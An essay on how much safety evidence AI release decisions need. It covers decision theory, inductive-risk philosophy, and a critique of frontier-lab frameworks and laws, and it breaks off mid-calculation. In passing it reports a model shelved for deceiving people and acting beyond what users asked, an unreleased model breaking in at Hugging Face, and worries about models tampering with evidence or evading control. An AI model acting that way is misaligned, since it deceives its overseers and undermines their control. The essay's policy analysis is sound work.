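# How Much Evidence Is Enough: Scaling Proof to the Stakes in AI Deployment Decisions

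## Why a costlier mistake calls for stronger evidence

Before a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, someone has to decide that the evidence of its safety is good enough. Testers try the model on a sample of tasks, look for dangerous abilities, attack its protections and sometimes study its internal computations, but there is still some chance that they have missed something. Statisticians, philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers worked on the question of how small that chance has to be long before anyone applied it to AI. A common answer is that it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2025) counts "risk proportionality" among the long-established norms of safety assurance. In August 2026, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at the AI company OpenAI, said that the company's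 safety requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see" (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

The principle is hard to dispute in that form, but it takes more work to say how much stronger the evidence must be when the possible harm is ten or a thousand times greater.

OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for directions. But holding the model back also meant forgoing its expected benefits. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1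 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that it was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, especially at handling tasks without human help.

OpenAI could have erred by releasing a dangerous model, which would have exposed people to harm, or by holding back a safe one, which would have deprived them of its benefits. No one can make both errors rarer with the same set of tests, because raising the bar stops more dangerous models but also more safe ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

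### The decision rule

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a model is either safe or dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a gain of B, releasing a dangerous one brings a loss of L, and holding the model back brings neither. Call the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far, p. The expected value of release is then (1 − p) × B − p × L. Release beats holding back only when that sum is above zero, which works out as

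p < B / (B + L).

If the loss would be as large as the gain, the limit on the probability that a model is unsafe is one half, and a decision-maker should release any model that is more likely safe than not. If the loss is 10 times the gain, the limit drops to 1/11, or about 9%. At 1,000 times the gain, it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease.

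That sets how sure one must be after seeing the evidence. How much evidence it takes to get there depends on how sure one was at the start. The strength of evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) sets out the method for legal decisions, starting from Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The odds on a claim before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds afterwards. In the paper's example, a 25% chance of snow is odds of 1 to 3, and weather data with a likelihood ratio of 3 turn that into even odds.

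For a release decision, the claim is that the model is safe, and the rule above amounts to requiring odds of at least L to B in favour of that claim. So the evidence needs a likelihood ratio greater than

(L / B) × (prior odds that the model is dangerous).

Suppose the decision-maker initially puts the chance of danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the loss is 10B, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 10/9, or about 1.1. Very weak evidence is enough because 10% is only slightly above the 9% limit. If the loss is 1,000B, the likelihood ratio must be at least 1,000/9, or about 111.

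Imagine a test that every safe model passes. To supply a ratio of 1.1, the test only has to catch one dangerous model in ten. To supply 111, it has to catch more than 99 in every hundred. The required strength of evidence goes up in proportion to the loss, as long as the gain and the prior stay put. (It doesn't follow that the testers need a hundred times as many tests. Likelihood ratios multiply, so two tests worth 10.6 each would do, provided that a dangerous model which slips through one is no likelier than other dangerous models to slip through the other. That is a large proviso.)

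Kaplow derives the mirror image of this rule for a regulator deciding whether to prohibit something, as in licensing nuclear power plants or approving drugs. His numbers show how far the stakes can outweigh the evidence. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient is healthy and the test result is uninformative. If treating a healthy person does a hundredth as much harm as treating a sick one does good, the doctor should treat anyway. Conversely, suppose an activity is initially 80% likely to be harmful, but a mistaken ban would do 100 times as much harm as a correct ban would prevent. Then even evidence of harm with a likelihood ratio of 10 does not justify a ban, because the rule requires 25. The rule favors caution only when the possible losses are larger than the possible gains, though people tend to cite it as a general reason for caution.

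Courts have long used something similar. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which means odds better than 1 to 1. Kaplow supposes, for illustration, that "clear and convincing evidence" means 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and that "beyond a reasonable doubt" means 90% or 95%, or odds of 9 or 19 to 1. Judges have been reluctant to define reasonable doubt, let alone put a number on it. On Kaplow's figures, releasing a model that might do 10B of damage requires roughly the assurance needed for a criminal conviction, and releasing one that might do 1,000B requires far more than any court demands. Kaplow objects that fixed standards ignore consequences. A "more likely than not" rule is right only when the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

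### Severity, tolerable risk and required confidence

Much of the debate about AI releases uses terms from company policies and safety engineering. It mostly concerns frontier models, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A developer's safety framework is its standing plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier models. Frameworks typically describe capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model's abilities less likely to lead to harm, such as a monitoring system that flags suspicious use to staff.

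OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems on its own, without prompts explaining how. In August 2026, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI said of its unreleased Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". TechSpot reported that OpenAI had slowed the model's release, and described the model as having critical capabilities, but OpenAI had said only that it lacked the evidence to rule them out.

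A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry was the first to formally introduce safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they later spread to healthcare, cars and other fields. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. The developer has to explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough, so a checklist of completed tests does not qualify. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics have objected that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners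 think they do.

Their paper includes a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model, which they offer as an illustration, not a standard. It usefully separates three quantities that people often confuse. The first is severity, and the sketch covers events that kill 1,000 people or more. The second is tolerable risk, the probability of that harm that the decision-maker will accept, which the sketch sets below one in ten million per year. The third is required confidence, meaning how sure one must be that the true risk is below that limit. The sketch includes the developer's explanation of how confident it is, but doesn't specify what level would be enough.

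Leaving out the confidence level can make a standard much weaker than its risk limit suggests, because a developer with only ordinary confidence of meeting a very strict limit may still face an average risk far above it. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the yearly risk is below a limit of one in ten million, but thinks the risk is about one in a thousand if the argument for safety is wrong. The average risk is then about one in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the risk were exactly zero whenever the argument was sound, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure of the argument to bring the average down to the limit.

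The B/(B + L) rule avoids this problem because it uses the averaged figure, which already accounts for the doubt. But few people trust themselves to put a single probability on a catastrophe. That is one reason to set a limit on the risk, as regulators in some other industries do, and then judge separately how well the evidence shows that the risk is below it. When the stakes rise, a decision-maker can lower the tolerable risk, raise the required confidence, or do both, though lowering the limit alone may change little in practice.

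### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether judgements about stakes can be kept out of the science. In AI testing, keeping them out would mean that testers establish whether a model is dangerous and someone else considers the consequences.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the best-known argument that scientists cannot accept or reject hypotheses without making value judgments. Rudner argued that no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles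 has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that figure high enough, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

He did not think that formal statistics avoided the problem. Using the common 5% significance level means accepting a certain rate of error, and he quoted a textbook's remark that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels.

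The obvious reply is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued for this using the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable, to some degree, that the whole batch is free of active virus. Whether that is probable enough to accept depends on whether a doctor means to inoculate children or a vet means to inoculate monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify the use. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will serve one of them badly. Even the most demanding standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own values.

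Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports the probability of a hypothesis is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability has that value, so the same question comes up again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. He acknowledged that his own position needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses, would be very awkward in practice, and looked nothing like real science, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without a probability attached. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his position, but he did not think they vindicated Rudner's.

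The two men agreed that whoever acts on a hypothesis should want more assurance when a mistake would be worse, but they disagreed about whose job it is to weigh the stakes. Releasing a model is a specific action, so on either view the decision should take the stakes into account. Jeffrey's vaccine example is still a caution for AI, because people can reuse a finding about a model in a different decision. It might be fair to conclude that a model cannot help someone build a weapon when planning a limited trial with a hundred known customers, but reckless to rely on that conclusion when deciding whether to publish the model for anybody to download and modify.

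The most damaging objection to Jeffrey came later, in Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists run this risk well before they have a probability to report. Her evidence comes from research on whether dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

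In the key study, published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the slides from the female rats at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Their tumour counts differed. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after the new count. A pathologist will understate the danger by calling every borderline case harmless and overstate it by calling every one cancerous. The experts also could not work blind, because the livers of heavily dosed rats showed visible signs of poisoning.

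Douglas found the same thing at other stages. A stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. Only a better or bigger experiment reduces both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Scientists then had to assume either that dioxin is harmless below some dose or that smaller doses carry less risk but never none. Countries that assumed a harmless dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those that did not.

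By the time a probability reaches the decision-maker, then, other people have already made choices that push it up or down. People who test AI models make similar choices when they decide how hard to push a model to show what it can do, what score counts as dangerous, and how to grade an ambiguous answer. If nobody records those choices, a board of directors or a regulator cannot correct for them. Douglas allows values to influence which errors to risk, but she does not treat wanting a conclusion to be true as evidence for it. Later work has moved in her direction. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) accepts that critics were right about flaws in Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

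### Where the rule strains

The calculation requires a figure for L, and none exists for the worst outcomes. Buhl and colleagues describe catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which sets a minimum for L but doesn't cap it. As L grows without limit, B/(B + L) shrinks towards zero and the required likelihood ratio also grows without limit. No possible evidence would then justify releasing anything, and the rule would no longer distinguish well-tested models from untested ones. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, where a large enough prize makes a bet rational at almost any odds. An enthusiast can likewise justify release on almost no evidence by imagining unlimited benefits.

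Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed such a rule, called minimax, for cases where nobody knows the prior probabilities. Jeffrey thought it an "unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy, because it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen whatever you choose. But he granted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, and admitted that there was no account of when it is.

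Priors are a problem even when everyone agrees about the losses. The required likelihood ratio changes with the starting probability of danger as follows.

| Prior probability of danger | Ratio needed if L = 10B | Ratio needed if L = 1,000B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 111 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,000 |

A ratio below 1 means that release would be justified even if the evidence pointed somewhat towards danger. Two people who accept the same test results and the same values for B and L can still disagree a hundredfold about how much evidence is enough, because their priors differ. A new kind of system has no long record from which to determine the right prior. Some of the argument over AI policy is probably a disagreement about priors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a varied camp of researchers and policymakers who want compelling evidence before governments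 commit to strong measures, which is a natural position for someone whose prior is in the top row.

A company also has more options than releasing or not releasing. It can usually wait and test further, giving up only what it loses through the delay rather than all of B. Because less is lost by waiting than by never releasing, the evidence for releasing today has to be stronger. A known evidence threshold also changes what developers build. Kaplow points out that drug approval affects which drugs companies research, and he derives a different threshold for rules meant to shape behaviour in advance.

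Lastly, B and L are sums over everyone affected, and the people who gain are often not the people who lose. In Douglas's dioxin case, too much regulation would harm industry, while too little would harm public health. Suppose that releasing a model could do 1,000B of damage, but the developer would collect all of the gain and bear only a hundredth of the loss, or 10B. With a 10% prior that the model is dangerous, the developer could sincerely consider evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 ample, while the public, counting the whole loss, should want evidence more than fifty times as strong.

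## What company frameworks and laws say about evidence, and what they leave out

Having developers publish their standards in advance is one protection against their counting only their own losses, because outsiders can then check whether they kept to those standards. Most leading AI companies now publish a safety framework, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made rules about these frameworks. The frameworks and laws are fairly specific about which harms count as severe and which model capabilities call for extra safeguards, but much vaguer about evidence. The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI give no tolerable probability of severe harm, no required level of confidence and no minimum number of tests, and the laws do not require any of these.

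### The documents

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) eight times since September 2023, and the current version, 3.4, dates from July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The current framework from xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, took effect on June 30.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how it meets its legal duties. When OpenAI published the second in May 2026, it said the first remained the foundation of its approach.

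On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, cites the doubts about Astra's hacking ability and a break-in by another unreleased model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes protections for each stage of a model's life, from isolated test environments during research to safeguards against misuse after release.

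California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Document | Harm covered | What triggers action | Words for enough evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Catastrophes such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems | Four capability or usage thresholds | A "strong argument"; "very high evidentiary standards" for some of the most advanced systems | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
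| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High and Critical thresholds in three areas | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Risk tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control | Risk "within acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" | OpenAI, with advice from the same group |
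| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | "Severe" harm and, at a lower level, "significant" harm | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" | Internal governance bodies |
| xAI, *Frontier AI Framework* | Harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Assessment before release and at least once a year | Risks "determined to be acceptable", with safety margins | xAI |
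| EU Code of Practice | Similar categories of large-scale risk | Risk tiers that the developer defines | Risk that is acceptable after a safety margin | The developer, under the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Thresholds that the developer defines | Left to the developer's framework | The developer |

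### A definition of harm is not a limit on risk

The deaths and dollars in the second column define which outcomes the rules cover, not how likely those outcomes are allowed to be. OpenAI's two figures for severe harm are far apart (thousands of casualties in one document, more than 50 deaths in the other) because the second document follows the legal definition. Readers can't tell from either figure whether OpenAI would release a model that had a one in 100 chance of causing such an outcome in a year, or would insist on one in a million. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, had one figure for the severity of the harm and another for its yearly probability.

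The legal definition covers "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no probability threshold, so someone still has to decide how small a chance can be before it stops being material.

The companies use numbers elsewhere. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. Anthropic also sets numbers for its procedures, promising to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and to ask outside reviewers for public comments within 30 days.

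Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and needs about 20% more computing power. OpenAI now requires the system for its most capable training runs, despite the added computing. But this engineering target covers only the speed of alerts and doesn't specify how often the system may fail to raise one.

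The numbers in company frameworks and laws mostly describe things a company can measure or promise directly. They don't specify how much danger or doubt is acceptable.

Sometimes the threshold itself lacks a number. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a model gives "meaningful" help to novices trying to create a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A trial with a few dozen volunteers might be enough to test whether a model enables all novices, but it would be nearly useless for testing whether it enables 0.01% of them, so nobody can work out how big the trial should be until OpenAI says which it means.

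### "Sufficient", "acceptable" and "strong"

The same critique is blunter about the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework's standard for safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is so general that it gives little guidance about any particular dangerous ability. The framework does give examples of evidence that safeguards work. But the critique objects that, for the risk of a model evading human control, an unspecified subset of the listed arguments would be enough, and that this subset could include ordinary behavioural tests. A model that misbehaves only rarely might pass such tests.

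Google DeepMind's rules are more elaborate but lead to a similar result. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower Tracked Capability Levels. It deems a model acceptable if it is below all of them. It may still release a model that reaches a level concerning misuse if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, what other public models can do, and how often related harm has happened before. Two careful people could weigh these factors and reach opposite conclusions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

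A model below the thresholds counts as acceptable, so a test that wrongly puts it there may remove the reason for any further safeguard. Google DeepMind tries to guard against this with "alert thresholds", designed to flag a model before it reaches a Critical level. It says it may adjust them if progress is too fast for its safety buffer, but how large that buffer should be is also a matter of judgment.

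Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry cover models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The developer of such a model should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. "Strong" describes the confidence required and "significantly" the risk tolerated, but both words are open to interpretation. Anthropic also says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations alone.

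Anthropic does promise to publish a report every three to six months explaining what risks remain after its safeguards and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. This is useful even without a number, since readers can at least find the step in the reasoning that looks weak. But if they find the argument only moderately strong, that doesn't show that Anthropic broke its own rule.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, in its original version of February 2025, used a different kind of threshold, based on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the danger, Meta would stop development. If the model would only give significant help, Meta would hold back its release until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate levels". This threshold is tied more closely to actual harm than a test score would be, but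 "moderate" has the same problem as "acceptable".

Astra shows how such wording works in practice. The *Preparedness Framework* set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, but it required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified one. In early August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, so it paused internal work that did not meet new security controls. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps), according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By August 18 it had also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, Axios reported. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had concluded from more tests that the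 model met the Critical threshold, and called for stronger safeguards.

The framework deserves some credit for this serious response, because a threshold OpenAI had published more than a year earlier led it to interrupt valuable work. But the company had to decide which safeguards would be enough after it already had a model it wanted to release, when it is hardest to be strict.

### Stricter demands at higher stakes

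The frameworks do reflect the principle of scaling evidence to the stakes. Google DeepMind (2025) described its framework as designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". The Tracked Capability Levels it added in 2026 are an example. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of the risk left after safeguards. A model that reaches a Critical level also needs a safety case to support that assessment.

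OpenAI varies when safeguards have to be in place, requiring them before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Anthropic varies how elaborate the safety argument is. When it is merely plausible that a model could carry out disastrous sabotage, a simple case may be enough, perhaps one based on what the model can't do. As the danger gets harder to rule out, the case should draw on monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about how the model tends to behave. Anthropic applies "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems might be doing much of the safety research, because a capable and deceptive model could have tampered with the evidence.

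The stakes do change what kind of evidence a company wants and when it wants it. But unlike the simple rule for release decisions, these documents don't specify how much stronger the evidence must be as the stakes rise. A reader can't tell whether a safety case supplies evidence twice as strong as an ordinary assessment or a thousand times as strong. Proportionality can also justify requiring less evidence as well as more. Google DeepMind uses it to limit precautions, which it wants to match the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

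### The pass mark that xAI dropped

One company, xAI, did publish a numerical pass mark in its August 2025 framework, which covered "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" (xAI, 2025). For the risk that a model pursues its own aims, xAI accepted any model with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether models under pressure will state things they don't believe.

A model could have met that standard while lying in 49% of the test cases. xAI said it planned to add other thresholds, but did not explain why it set this one at one half. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the criterion and objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment. The objection seems right, because lying under pressure in a short test is some evidence about a model's character but is only distantly related to the probability of a disaster. xAI offered no calculation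 to connect the two.

In the next version, from December 2025, xAI still promised quantitative thresholds. In the June 2026 version, it replaced them in its rules on accepting risk with safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This version is broader and in some ways more thorough. The old threshold was a bad one, but anyone with access to the model could have run MASK and checked whether xAI was meeting it. xAI did not replace it with a better number, and nobody outside the company can check whether it is following the new rule.

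### What the laws require

In its new wording, xAI says it assesses remaining risk by considering "the scale and probability of harm" and adding "appropriate safety margins". The two sentences that say this are identical to two in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published a month earlier. Both companies were writing for the EU Code, which calls for developers to set criteria for accepting risk, define measurable risk tiers, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. OpenAI sets out its tiers, but xAI's section on accepting risk refers to reviewing "the risk tiers" for each category without listing any.

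Testers rarely bring out everything a model can do, so a company should leave a safety margin by treating the model as somewhat more capable than its test results show. OpenAI's 2025 framework described test results as a lower bound on ability, and its critics replied that a safety decision needs an upper bound, with a buffer to allow for better elicitation. OpenAI's newer document mentions margins and gives the example of treating a model as past a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out, but it doesn't say how large a margin should be.

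The Code leaves that to each developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drafted a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) based mainly on the Code. Under this framework, the developer sets the margin according to its own uncertainty and proceeds only when it deems the risk acceptable. In a later draft, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), METR says it does not consider the example state of the art.

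California requires less. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, follow it, and avoid materially misleading statements about it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not limit how much risk the framework may allow.

A law that makes companies keep their promises without saying what they must promise rewards vague promises, and may discourage precision. Prosecutors and journalists can check a company's claim that it accepts a one in a million chance of catastrophe much more easily than a claim that the risk is "acceptable". There is no evidence that this is why xAI dropped its pass mark, and the December version of its framework, which claimed to comply with the California law, still promised quantitative thresholds.

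New York almost went further. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill didn't quantify "unreasonable" either, but it would have let a court disagree with the developer about how much risk was too much. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

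### Grades from outside

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), the most detailed outside assessment, supports this reading. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the scores are low not only because some companies lag behind others. Nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance. The scores predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks, depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria, and measure the quality of the documents rather than the safety of the models.

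METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, along with older versions of them, without grading them. The capability threshold is first among the elements they share. That fits the pattern in the newer documents, where companies are most precise about what would worry them.

A third assessment, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers the companies' conduct more broadly. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led the other area, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. Such a ranking gives companies a reason to compete on safety, but coming first doesn't mean the evidence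 for any particular release was good enough.

The reviewers also worry about who makes the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the 2026 update an improvement but finds its governance section "thin" and its reliance on internal judgment little changed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees those leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust hear about the decision afterwards, but both must approve it when a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major part.

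Anthropic goes further than the others in planning for outside review, but requires it only in limited circumstances, such as when a report on a model capable enough to automate AI research omits information that a reasonable outsider would need. It also pays a third party to check roughly once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether it reached the right conclusions.

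### Why the companies avoid numbers

Most of the reasons the companies give concern the immaturity of the science. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, so it asks for arguments instead of fixed tests. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for relying on subjective analysis. xAI says it is difficult to predict the probability of particular scenarios in which people lose control of a model.

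OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

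These are good reasons not to fix the tests years in advance. Constantin reported, for example, that according to OpenAI, most of its own framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. A rule that named particular tests would have gone out of date even faster.

They are much weaker as reasons for not stating a tolerable risk. Deciding what probability of catastrophe to accept is a value judgment, so it needn't wait for better tests. A company could publish a limit and admit that it can't yet prove compliance. Both OpenAI and xAI also say that they estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity, at least for some risks. It is hard to see how they can use such an estimate to settle a decision without at least a rough figure to compare it with.

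Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility may leave developers with very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer that outside bodies, probably under national regulation, decide which safety arguments are adequate, and that countries agree on common standards of evidence.

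## The view that tolerable risk should be set in numbers first

An outside body that judged developers' safety arguments would need a standard. One proposal is to first set a numerical limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be, and then ask for evidence that a model stays within it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a detailed case for this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They point out that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not anyone calculates it. A company might, for example, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If so, it would be better for the company to know that and for the public to have a say in it.

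A limit of this kind is called a risk threshold. It might allow the chance of cybercriminals using a model to do a certain amount of damage to rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls these a proxy for risk and contrasts them with the practice of combining severity with likelihood in older safety-critical industries.

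The proxy can overstate or understate risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and pay less attention to how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences. So people who want numbers first are not necessarily asking for more caution.

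### Why fix the limit in advance

The best argument for setting the number first is that a company with an expensive finished model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and a limit chosen beforehand makes that harder. OpenAI had no such limit for Astra.

A limit in deaths or dollars also lets a company compare different dangers. If it sets its capability thresholds for hacking and for biology separately, it may unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk in one as in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that careful risk estimates could prevent this mismatch without any limit. A regulator that sets a limit also doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date. But it needs enough expertise to check the developers' estimates, and may have to make its own.

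Numbers would also make rules easier to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that nobody can consistently enforce a threshold of "meaningful uplift" for biological weapons without one. (Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model.)

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can apply it directly by estimating a model's risk and, if the risk is too high, adding safeguards until it meets the threshold, as most industries with risk thresholds do. Or it can use the threshold indirectly, to work out which capabilities would make the risk too high, and set its capability thresholds there.

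They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide releases, so they want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds should inform release decisions rather than dictate them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outsiders involved. If the estimates improve, companies can rely more on risk thresholds.

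### From a risk limit to a capability limit

An example with invented figures shows how the indirect method works. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 0.001 extra catastrophes a year because of a model, or one every thousand years on average. Suppose also that experts expect 20 serious attempts a year to cause such a catastrophe, all by people who could use the model. If the model raises each attempt's chance of success by u, it adds 20 × u catastrophes a year. So

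20 × u ≤ 0.001, which means u ≤ 0.00005.

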